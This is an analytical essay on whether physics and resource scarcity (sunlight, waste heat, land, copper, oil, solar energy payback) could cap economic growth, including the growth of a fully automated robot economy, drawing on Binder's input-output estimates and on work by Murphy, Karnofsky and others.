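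But two eras are a very small sample, and both ended in faster growth, not in a ceiling. Hanson calculated when the industrial era would end if it lasted for as many doublings as one of the earlier two. He got 1976 using one era and 1996 using the other, and both dates had already passed.

The better measure depends on what might cause the cap. Years suit a danger such as an asteroid strike, which is equally likely whether the economy is growing quickly or slowly. A shortage of copper depends on how much copper people use, so output is a better measure than time. Output is still imperfect, because it can rise without more copper. Tonnes of metal or units of energy would be better still, but a forecaster would also have to predict how much value people could get from each tonne or unit.

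### Where the 40% estimate comes from

Erdil and Besiroglu used the same kind of rule but counted something else, the acceleration of growth. They estimate that the growth rate of the world economy has risen by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about thirtyfold, since the agricultural era. One bottleneck appeared during that acceleration. Population growth slowed, and it could no longer speed up along with output. Explosive growth would require the growth rate to rise by one more order of magnitude, from about 3% to 30% a year. The chance that another bottleneck appears first is then

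1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%.

The commenter mentioned this estimate but described the 1.5 orders of magnitude as how much the economy had grown before population became a bottleneck. That cannot be right, because output in De Long's preferred series rises by about 3.5 orders of magnitude between 10,000 BC and 1900. The mistake matters because the 40% is the chance of a bottleneck before growth reaches 30% a year, however large the economy is by then. The estimate is about a limit on the growth rate and is little help in judging whether there is a hard ceiling.

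To reach the yearly doubling that Davidson and Hadshar discuss, growth would have to rise from 3% to 100% a year, which is another 1.5 orders of magnitude. The same method puts the chance of meeting a bottleneck on the way higher, at 50%.

The result is also sensitive to a technical choice. Sevilla and Erdil give two formulas for a record that already contains an event. If the forecaster has fitted the length of the record to the event, the formula gives 40%. If the length was fixed independently, the event counts as additional evidence that such events are common, and the chance of avoiding another is

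(1 + 1/1.5)^−2 = 36%.

The chance of a bottleneck is then 64%. Which formula applies is debatable, because the acceleration ended around the time the bottleneck appeared.

Neither figure is specific to natural resources. Erdil and Besiroglu considered any input that investment could not increase quickly enough, and their one past example was human population. AI workers would remove that bottleneck. A shortage of copper or electricity is only one way another might arise.

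They started at 40% and lowered it after looking at specific evidence. In their model, growth can accelerate if raising both labour and capital by 1% raises output by more than about 0.68%, and they think the true figure is well above that. They also estimate that land and energy could support at least a hundredfold increase in output, even without better efficiency. An economy could grow by 30% a year for almost 18 years before reaching that limit. They took China's experience as a sign that capital could accumulate fast enough, since 30% is only twice the rate China briefly reached.

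Some of their evidence was less encouraging, and they accept that growth might accelerate only briefly and stop short of 30% a year. They still think such a bottleneck is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, with a probability "substantially smaller" than 40%. They base their confidence on these details about land, energy and capital, because the historical rule alone was much less reassuring.

### Where such rules break down

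The simple rule assumes that each additional unit of growth has the same chance of hitting a cap. There is no strong reason to expect this of natural resources. The chance might rise as people use up the richest ores and the best sites, or fall as they learn to replace one material with another.

The rule also assumes that a cap exists and that the economy will reach it if growth continues long enough. Anyone who thinks the value of output might grow without limit, even with a fixed supply of materials, should lower all the percentages in the table.

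When the record is short, the rule gives far too high a chance of a cap. By De Long's estimates, world output grew by about a sixth between 10,000 BC and 8000 BC. Applied to those 2,000 years, the rule would have given a 94% chance of a cap within the next order of magnitude, but output has since grown by almost five orders of magnitude. Davidson makes a similar criticism of Laplace's original rule, which gives any new event a 50% chance of occurring in the first trial. That rule gave artificial general intelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson's final estimate was 8%, because he used evidence from other technologies to set a lower starting probability.

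Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule for forecasts that cover a much longer period than the record. Thirty annual doublings would be twice as much growth, in orders of magnitude, as the previous 10,000 years, so the 67% figure is already questionable. They also recommend using background knowledge where it is available.

Davidson and Hadshar have estimated how far energy use could grow. If each unit of output continued to need as much energy as it does now, their estimate would put the ceiling on output three to four orders of magnitude above today's level. The chance of reaching the ceiling within one order of magnitude of further growth would then be close to zero instead of 18%, and the chance of reaching it within nine would be close to 100% instead of 67%.

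## Does physics set a ceiling on GDP, and how far away is it?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, based on the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sunlight, waste heat, land and matter all limit how much power people can use and how much they can build. GDP measures value, so these limits cap GDP only if people cannot keep getting more value from the same energy and materials.

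### How much energy could people use?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts world energy use in 2025 at 655 exajoules, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* gives just over 600. Either total averages about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) over the year. Sunlight delivers an average of 340 watts to each square metre of the planet, according to NASA's *Earth's Energy Budget*. Over the whole surface, that is about 173,000 terawatts, or 8,700 times present energy use.

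Erdil and Besiroglu found much less room for growth. They compared 44,000 terawatts of sunlight with 40 terawatts of energy use, a ratio of 1,100, and concluded that energy use could grow by three orders of magnitude. Their figure for energy use is about twice the current one. Their figure for sunlight comes from a NASA leaflet, *The Balance of Power in the Earth-Sun System* (2005), whose numbers are inconsistent. The leaflet gives an average of 342 watts per square metre, which comes to 174,000 terawatts over the Earth's whole surface, four times the total it prints. The printed total is the average multiplied by the area of the Earth's disc, which is a quarter of its surface area. Correcting both inputs raises the room for growth to nearly four orders of magnitude. Davidson and Hadshar started from 200,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is slightly high but fits their range of three to four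 orders of magnitude.

Nobody could capture all of this energy. Clouds, air and bright surfaces reflect 29% of sunlight back to space, and the atmosphere absorbs another 23%. The ground and sea absorb the remaining 48%, or about 163 watts per square metre. If solar panels covered all the world's land and turned a fifth of that into electricity, they would supply about 240 times present energy use. That electricity might replace up to three times as much energy from fuel, because two-thirds of today's energy supply goes to waste as heat. Better panels, or panels at sea, would raise the total. When Davidson and Hadshar estimated how many robots the Earth could power, they assumed the robots could use 5% of sunlight, about 500 times present energy use.

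Nuclear fusion could supply more energy. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to meet present energy demand for 25 billion years. With that much fuel, the limit would be the heat the reactors gave off.

### How much would waste heat warm the planet?

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Burning coal or fusing deuterium releases heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up, so the Earth has to become warmer until it radiates the extra energy into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a simple formula for the warming. With present values for the Earth, it becomes

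warming = 288 × [(1 + *q*/238)^(1/4) − 1].

Here 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvin (15°C), *q* is waste heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the sunlight the planet absorbs, in the same units. The formula contains a fourth root because a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

Waste heat, *q*, is now about 0.04 watts per square metre. At 100 times present energy use, *q* would be 4 watts per square metre, and the warming would be 288 × [(1 + 4/238)^(1/4) − 1], or about 1.2°C.

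| Energy use, as a multiple of today's | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.1°C |
| 100 | 4 | 1.2°C |
| 1,000 | 40 | 11°C |
| 10,000 | 400 | 80°C |

These figures are probably too low, because the formula holds clouds, ice and water vapour constant. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of the heat that industrial regions might release by 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The gap could be wider over the long run. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air also adds about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by about 3°C once the oceans have finished warming.

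Davidson and Hadshar wrote that the Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced much more energy than it receives from the sun. But even a thousandfold increase in energy use, which would equal only about an eighth of incoming sunlight, would heat the world by 11°C or more. The tolerable limit for energy from fossil or nuclear fuels is therefore closer to two orders of magnitude above current use than to four. More efficient machines would let people do more within that limit, but would not change how much heat the planet could shed.

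Solar power causes less warming because the sunlight would reach the Earth anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Suppose a desert reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels on it reflect 10%. For every 100 watts that fall on them, the panels absorb 90 watts where the sand absorbed 70, so the planet gains 20 watts. If the panels turned everything they absorbed into electricity, the extra heat would be 22% of the power they supplied. At a more realistic efficiency of 20%, they would supply 18 watts, so they would add about 1.1 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three. Over the sea, which reflects very little light, panels might add hardly any heat.

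### Land and matter

Erdil and Besiroglu also considered land. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. The built-up area could therefore grow 67-fold, which they round to two orders of magnitude.

Land is a less strict limit than heat, because people can build upwards, in deserts or at sea. But factories would have to share the land with farms, forests and power stations. Solar panels producing 33 watts per square metre would have to cover about 61 million square kilometres to supply 100 times present energy use. If each unit of electricity replaced three units of fuel, the panels would need 20 million square kilometres, still 13 times today's built-up area.

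The amount of matter on Earth is fixed too, but people can use it again. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) objects that the second law of thermodynamics rules out perfect recycling. Some metal will always end up as dust or rust. But the law does not determine how much is lost, and the lost atoms stay on the planet, where people could recover more of them by using more energy. A shortage of matter would then increase the demand for energy, and energy would set the final limit.

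### How long would the headroom last?

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy has energy use grow by 2.3% a year, because that rate is close to the average of the past century and gives a tenfold increase every hundred years. Nachtrieb and Smith suggest that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. The table compares these rates with the annual doubling that Davidson and Hadshar discuss.

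| Energy use, as a multiple of today's | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years at annual doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 33 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 49 | 10 |
| 8,700 (all sunlight reaching the Earth) | 400 | 65 | 13 |
| 19 trillion (the sun's entire output) | 1,340 | 220 | 44 |

If the economy doubled every year, errors in the estimated limit would hardly change how soon growth reached it. Correcting Erdil and Besiroglu's inputs makes the sunlight ceiling about eight times as high, which adds 90 years of growth at 2.3% a year but only three years of annual doubling. Fusion fuel that would last 25 billion years at the present rate of use would last about 890 years if demand grew by 2.3% a year, and 34 years if it doubled annually. Waste heat would make the Earth too hot to live on long before the fuel ran out.

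At ordinary growth rates, people therefore have centuries to prepare for these limits. But an automated economy that doubled every year could reach them within one or two decades unless it used much less energy per unit of output.

### Expansion into space

Solar collectors orbiting the sun could avoid the Earth's limits on heat and land. The sun emits about 19 trillion times as much energy as people now use. To use more than that, an economy would need other stars, and nothing can travel to them faster than light.

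After *t* years, expansion in every direction at the speed of light fills a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years. The sphere's volume is proportional to *t*³, and so, roughly, is the number of stars inside it. The volume grows by a fraction of about 3/*t* a year, so its growth rate falls from 3% after 100 years to 0.3% after 1,000.

Steady exponential growth at any rate eventually overtakes this cubic growth. Between year 100 and year 1,000, the sphere becomes 1,000 times as large, while an economy growing by 2% a year becomes 55 million times as large. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, the speed of light would start to limit growth of 2.3% a year once the sphere's radius reached about 130 light-years. For an economy that doubles every year, the radius would be 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star beyond the sun. Even the cubic rate would not last, because our galaxy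 is a disc. Once the sphere was wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars within reach would grow only as the square of time.

Space therefore raises the ceiling on physical output enormously, but the maximum rate at which output can grow falls over time. No technology allowed by known physics could sustain even 1% annual growth in energy use for tens of thousands of years.

### Can value grow when energy use cannot?

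Economies produce more value from each unit of energy than they used to. According to the Energy Institute, energy demand rose sixfold over the past 75 years while the world economy grew 14-fold, so output per unit of energy rose by about 1.1% a year. The pace was faster in 2025, when the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that world GDP grew by 3.1% and energy demand by 1.3%. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that AI software could let GDP rise while total energy use falls, but adds that people have almost always used any energy that was freed up.

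Murphy argues that efficiency gains cannot replace growth in energy use for long. Electric motors already convert 80% to 90% of their energy into motion. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs, but physics limits any further gain for white light to a factor of about three. He expects less than a tenfold further improvement in most uses. After that, growth would have to come from activities that need little energy or material, such as counselling or trading art.

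Murphy then asks what would happen if physical output stopped growing when it made up half the economy, while GDP continued to grow by 2.3% a year. After a century the economy would be ten times as large, so physical goods would make up 5% of it. After two centuries they would make up 0.5%. Food, energy and materials would cost almost nothing relative to people's incomes, even though everyone needed them and nobody could produce more. Murphy considers this absurd, because one rich person could buy the whole supply and then raise the price. He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of the economy, and that this minimum would stop growth. If the share could not fall below 25%, for example, GDP could at most double after physical output levelled off.

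Economists reply that better quality and new ideas can add value without adding matter. A medicine that cures a disease is worth more than one that eases the symptoms, even if both pills weigh the same. Economists also dispute Murphy's point about prices. They argue that air is free even though it is essential and fixed in supply, and that anyone who tried to buy up all of a resource would drive up its price as they bought. The comparison with air is weak, because there is more air than anyone can use, whereas Murphy describes an economy that uses all the energy it can get. But a resource can account for a small share of income without having a low price. If incomes rise tenfold and the food bill stays the same, food's share of income falls by nine-tenths without farmers earning any less.

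A more basic problem with Murphy's calculation is that it holds the price of physical goods constant relative to everything else. Suppose instead that their relative price rises so that they always take half of all spending. If their quantity is fixed and the quantity of other goods and services grows by 2.3% a year, GDP grows by about half that rate, or 1.15% a year. Growth can then continue indefinitely without food and energy ever becoming nearly free.

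This is the Cobb-Douglas economy again. If the elasticity of substitution were below one, growth would stop, as Murphy predicts. So his conclusion may be right, but it depends on how readily people accept better services in place of more physical goods, which his argument about prices does not establish.

Services also use energy. Murphy points out in an interview with UC San Diego Today that even a virtual life needs physical resources to build and run the computers. With a fixed supply of power, virtual worlds could keep improving only if programmers got more value from each calculation or engineers cut the energy each calculation uses. Physics limits how far engineers can cut that energy, but nobody knows of a similar limit on the value of a calculation.

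### Several world economies per atom

Holden Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that even value cannot grow at today's rate for very long. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times as large. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. An economy that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in about 235 years.

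Some readers answered that creativity could keep making life better without more matter. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, agrees that this is possible in theory, since a single experience would be enough if people valued it at 10^71 times the world's present annual output. But someone who valued it that much and did not mind risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it.

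Karnofsky also imagines that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a perfect year, in which each second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Growth of 2% a year would pass that level after about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) He finds it much more likely that growth will slow, or that people will learn how to arrange matter to create the most value and quickly approach the limit.

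The argument makes 10,000 more years of 2% growth look very unlikely, but it gives little reason to expect a ceiling within the next thousandfold increase in GDP, which would still leave 10^67 atoms for every economy the size of today's. The gamble also makes such growth seem stranger than it would be. People usually value extra income less as they get richer, so GDP could rise 10^71-fold without making anyone's life 10^71 times as good. Karnofsky avoids this by assuming that growth is "really real", so that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is valuable about output today, but GDP statistics do not measure that value.

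### What do very long comparisons of GDP measure?

To measure growth, statisticians have to value goods from different years at the same prices, and the result depends on which prices they choose. Suppose an economy produces 90 loaves of bread at $1 each and one unit of computing at $10. Fifty years later it still produces 90 loaves at $1 each, but it now produces 1,000 units of computing at one cent each.

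The same change in the quantities of bread and computers raises output about 101-fold at the old prices, from $100 to $10,090, but by only 11% at the new prices, from $90.01 to $100. Statisticians usually avoid choosing between the two by comparing each year with the next and multiplying the results together, which gives a *chained index*. If computing took 10% of spending throughout, the chained index would double.

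The choice makes little difference for neighbouring years, because prices and products change only slightly, but over centuries the differences can build up to orders of magnitude. New products make the comparison harder still, since nobody in 1800 could buy an antibiotic or a phone call at any price. De Long tried to allow for this with his fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods.

Erdil and Besiroglu note that statistical agencies can take years to include new products, and that GDP leaves out much of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. They still doubt that such errors would hide explosive growth, partly because early GDP estimates in rich countries do not differ systematically from later revisions. That is good evidence that statisticians apply their methods consistently from year to year, but it cannot show that a chain of thousands of yearly comparisons measures how much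 better off people have become.

A chained index does not remove physical limits either. In the bread example, GDP doubles each time computing grows a thousandfold. Reaching Karnofsky's 3 × 10^70 this way would take about 10^700 times as much computing, far more than the galaxy could power. The index could keep rising only if people kept inventing new things to want. Each might start out expensive, become cheap and then give way to the next.

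Physicists and economists largely agree on the facts about sunlight, waste heat and the speed of light. Published estimates of how much room for growth remains differ mostly because they use different inputs, which anyone can check. Whether better services can make up for a fixed supply of energy depends on what people want and what engineers can build, and evidence could in principle settle it. Some of the dispute is only about what to call growth. Murphy accepts that innovation and improvement could continue after what he calls quantitative growth has ended, but if statisticians put a price on those improvements, they would record them as GDP growth.

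These measurement questions matter less for robots that build more robots. Machines are physical output, so the limits on energy and heat would apply to them however statisticians measured GDP.

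## How much would scarce materials and energy slow an automated economy?

Machines that build machines need metal, power and other machines, and governments collect figures on how much of each an industry uses. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used these figures to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow. His estimates do not rely on the record of past growth.

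### Input-output tables

The figures come from input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the tables to study how quickly industry could prepare for another war.

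Suppose an economy has only two industries, mining and manufacturing, and robots do all the work. Both industries use the same kind of machine, which contains 10 tonnes of metal.

| | To supply 1 tonne of metal a year | To build 1 machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Metal used up each year | none | 10 tonnes |
| Machines at work | 1/40 | 1 |

If there are 100 machines, the economy grows fastest with 20 in the mines and 80 in the factories. The mines then supply 800 tonnes of metal a year, exactly enough for the factories to build 80 machines. With only 10 machines in the mines, there would be metal for just 40 new machines. With 50 in the mines, metal would pile up because the factories could build only 50.

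The economy can therefore add machines at a rate of at most 80% of its stock a year, or 0.8. This is its *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, they help build others in the same year, so the stock grows by 123% in a year and doubles in about ten months. Binder quotes rates in this continuous form. Dividing 0.69 by the rate gives the doubling time in years.

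If the ore becomes poorer and the mines need twice as many machines for each tonne of metal, the growth rate falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If they need ten times as many, it falls to 0.29. The loss is large because a fifth of the machines worked in mines to begin with. If only one in a hundred had worked there, a tenfold rise in the machines needed per tonne would have reduced the growth rate by 8%.

With hundreds of industries, a computer finds the rate *g* at which

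*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment and buildings it needs.

This method allows less substitution than the Cobb-Douglas function, because every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. But it assumes that every input, including metal and power, comes from an industry that can expand. Scarcity therefore slows growth by making mines and power stations more expensive, and it stops growth only if a deposit runs out and nothing can replace it.

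### How fast could the economy double?

Binder used American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. He added one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres, and replaced all human labour with their output. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and a server with eight AI chips replaces the mental work of more than a hundred workers. The server estimate is based on a comparison with the human brain that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate in the second row of the table would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

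Each row of the table adds a complication to the row above it. The middle columns assume that factories run day and night with normal stops for maintenance, and the last two columns assume that they never stop.

| | Growth rate, normal stops | Doubling time | Growth rate, no stops | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
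| Mines and wells need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| New buildings and equipment take time | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

So before consumption, the economy doubles every 9 to 14 months, close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year, which used far less detailed data. Results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour and today's working hours, a coarser set of tables gives growth rates of 0.39 for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France.

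An economy growing this fast would produce little besides what it needs to keep growing. Machinery's share of output would be 16 times what it is in the United States today, and the share of basic metals would be 11 times as large.

Scarce resources slow growth mildly in the third row, by 5% to 11%. However, the doubling of capital costs in that row is only a rough allowance, and it suits some resources much better than others.

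### Metals

The next table shows the growth rate when particular mines or wells need more capital for each unit they produce. Without any increase, the rate is 0.788.

| What becomes more expensive | Twice the capital | Ten times | Twenty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Coal | 0.783 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
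| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| All mining and drilling | 0.695 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

Metal mining is such a small part of the economy that even a twentyfold increase in its costs would do limited damage, provided miners can keep expanding supply without costs rising further than that.

Iron is the main metal in machines and buildings, and it is abundant. Its poorest ores are about half as rich as its best, so Binder estimates that the capital needed per tonne would rise by at most 40% in an economy ten times today's size.

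Copper is the common metal most likely to slow an automated economy. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. When ore is half as rich, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper, so Binder assumes they also need twice the capital. Almost all the copper people have ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the stock of wiring and machinery would take about another 800 million tonnes.

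Binder estimates that in an economy twice as large as today's, miners would have to work ore with 0.37% copper, and each tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital as now. In an economy five times as large, the ore would contain 0.25% copper and each tonne would take twice as much capital. In one ten times as large, the figures would be 0.15% and 3.3 times. He calculates that depletion of all metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 over the economy's first several doublings.

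He also warns that these smooth estimates probably stop holding when the economy reaches around ten times its current size. In copper ore, the metal forms grains of its own minerals, which miners can separate from crushed rock. In ordinary rock, copper atoms are scattered through other minerals, and miners would have to break down the whole rock chemically to extract them. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that very little rock falls between these two types. Geologists put this *mineralogical barrier* at about 0.1% copper, and extraction below it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

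Miners might run out of ore before they reached the barrier. An economy growing at 0.59 a year expands tenfold in just under four years. If copper use grew in step with the economy, that expansion would require another 7,200 million tonnes. Binder cites estimates that all the world's deposits, including undiscovered ones, contain 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes.

Growth might continue even if metals had to be mined from ordinary rock. If the pattern in the table held at much higher costs, a hundredfold increase in the cost of copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the growth rate to about 0.63, and a thousandfold increase to about 0.22. Growth would probably be slower still, because supplying the extra energy would require more power stations.

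But manufacturers would switch to aluminium long before copper became that expensive. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one at half the weight, although it is thicker. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Replacing all 800 million tonnes of copper with half that weight of aluminium would use about 6,000 terawatt-hours, roughly a fifth of the electricity the world generates in a year. A copper shortage would therefore mostly increase demand for electricity.

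Rarer metals may be harder to replace. Dysprosium helps the magnets in motors withstand heat. Binder estimates that producing a tonne of it would take seven times as much capital in an economy ten times as large. To get enough, miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Magnets without rare earths store about a tenth as much energy as those with them. One type of equipment for making hydrogen needs iridium, of which mines produce only seven or eight tonnes a year, but another type works without it.

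A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. Electronics manufacturers need some gold, but far more is held as jewellery and bars, which they could buy and melt down.

Input-output tables are a poor way to find bottlenecks like these. The 2017 tables put gold and iron mining in the same industry, so they could not show that a factory's production was held up by a shortage of a few kilograms of one metal.

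### Oil and the switch to electricity

People have used about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of past consumption, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and machines that exist now. Building the same amount again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses in the meantime. At that rate, the remaining oil would run out when the world had 2.5 to 3 times its present stock of buildings and machines.

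Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large as today's. Coal could support a much larger one, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Oil shortages would not cap output at three times its present level, because oil has substitutes. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and Binder agreed that his limit applies only to today's production methods. Electric motors could also replace fuel-burning engines. But power stations that burn no fuel cost more to build, and their number would have to grow with the rest of the economy.

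The table shows Binder's growth rates for economies that get all their power from one source, at the costs that American government researchers project for 2030. The growth rates don't account for construction delays.

| Source of power | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas wells needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
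| Wind, without storage | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Giving up fossil fuels for nuclear or solar power would cut the growth rate by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.45 a year. Over ten years, output would grow about 90-fold instead of 2,700-fold. Nordhaus also found that energy slowed growth much more than minerals did, but he studied an economy that grew by less than 2% a year.

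Construction delays like those in the earlier table would lengthen the doubling times to about 19 months for nuclear power and 21 for solar. Binder writes that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double. He meant the third row of his summary to include the slowdown from replacing fossil fuels, but these more detailed estimates show a larger slowdown. The range of 9 to 14 months therefore looks too short for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels, unless power plants become cheaper to build.

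The solar estimate may be optimistic too. Another comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of batteries cannot provide reliable power through the night, and Binder agreed. Four hours of storage reduces the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.45, and twelve hours would reduce it to less than 0.3 if the cost rises in proportion. Factories could run only by day instead, but then expensive machines would stand idle at night.

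### Energy payback time

Solar power slows growth because a solar farm takes a long time to produce as much energy as it took to build. This is its *energy payback time*. If the payback time is 300 days, and all the farm's output goes into building more farms, solar capacity can grow at a rate of at most 365/300, or about 1.2, per year. At that rate it doubles about every 210 days, and free robots and unlimited metal would not make it double any faster.

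Better factories cannot overcome this limit. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that an automated economy could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year if it used production methods better suited to cheap labour. It would not need offices or driver's cabs, and it could revive methods from as early as 1947 that used more workers and less machinery. Binder did not recalculate the effects of depletion for these methods.

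With some of these changes, and before accounting for construction delays, Binder finds a growth rate of 1.15 for an economy that runs on fossil fuels and 0.48 for one that runs on solar power. In the solar economy, electricity generation takes about 1.6 years to produce as much energy as went into its equipment and supply chain, which by itself limits growth to 0.64. Making iron and steel takes about three weeks to produce as much steel as it needs. If energy were free, the growth rate would rise only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would limit growth.

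Engineers could shorten the payback time by building less durable solar farms. Manufacturers now make panels to last 25 years outdoors, and much of the material in them is there for protection. An economy that doubled every few months would get most of its power from recently built panels, so durability would matter much less.

Binder designed a minimal solar power system to last one year. Robots would unroll thin plastic film over the ground. Perovskites, crystals that absorb light in very thin layers, would coat the film. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium cables would carry it up to 1,000 kilometres. If producing the materials took as much energy as it does now, the system with storage and long cables would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

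The factories that make the film, cables and batteries also take energy to build. After including these factories and their construction time, Binder calculates shortest doubling times of nine to 23 days for four versions of the system. Even if materials spent up to twelve days in transit between each stage of production, the doubling times would stay between about ten days and a month. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the doubling time would be about 32 days before counting delays.

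Nobody has built such a system. Manufacturers do not yet make the panels at scale, and researchers have tested a catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder also relied on the AI model Claude to help design the system and to estimate the size of the factories. The result is a limit on how fast energy supply could grow with advanced engineering. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and he thinks they might take longer to multiply.

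At 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts, and copper only after panels covered much of the land. Seawater contains far more iodine than the known reserves, and other designs might avoid caesium. But these quantities are for building the system once, and the panels last only a year, so people would have to recycle nearly all the scarce elements every year or find new supplies.

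### Could supply expand fast enough from today's level?

The von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has many shops and offices but too few factories that make machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly the United States could change this mix without reducing anyone's consumption. Machinery and metal production could double within months, but energy production would take longer because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. With half of output reinvested and a six-month delay before new capital starts work, energy production would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3.

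Delays do more damage when growth is fast, because materials waiting in a half-built factory could otherwise have been producing more machines. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple formula for an economy with one industry. If all new capital waits *T* years before it starts work, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* × e^(*gT*) = *g*₀,

where *g*₀ is the rate without delays. Starting from 0.79, a wait of six months lowers the rate to 0.59 and a wait of two years lowers it to 0.37. A wait of just over four years would keep growth below 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. For the solar economy, which starts from 0.45, about two years would be enough. But to hold growth at 3% a year, the wait would have to exceed 90 years in either economy. Long delays could prevent explosive growth without coming close to restoring ordinary growth.

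Binder assumes that materials wait an average of one month when used for equipment and six months when used for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Materials arrive throughout construction, so their average wait is only about half that time.

Power grids take much longer to expand. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that companies can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but that large transformers take two to four years to arrive and high-voltage power lines routinely take seven to ten years or more. Permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits take up much of the time for power lines.

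*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and that electricity supply is barely keeping up with demand. Chip packaging, the work of mounting processors and memory together, is also in short supply, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

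These shortages slow building but have not capped it. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that data centres' electricity use grew rapidly even as bottlenecks tightened. Doubling that use by 2030 would mean growth of about 15% a year. But data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, and an automated economy would need the whole supply to grow at several times that 15% rate.

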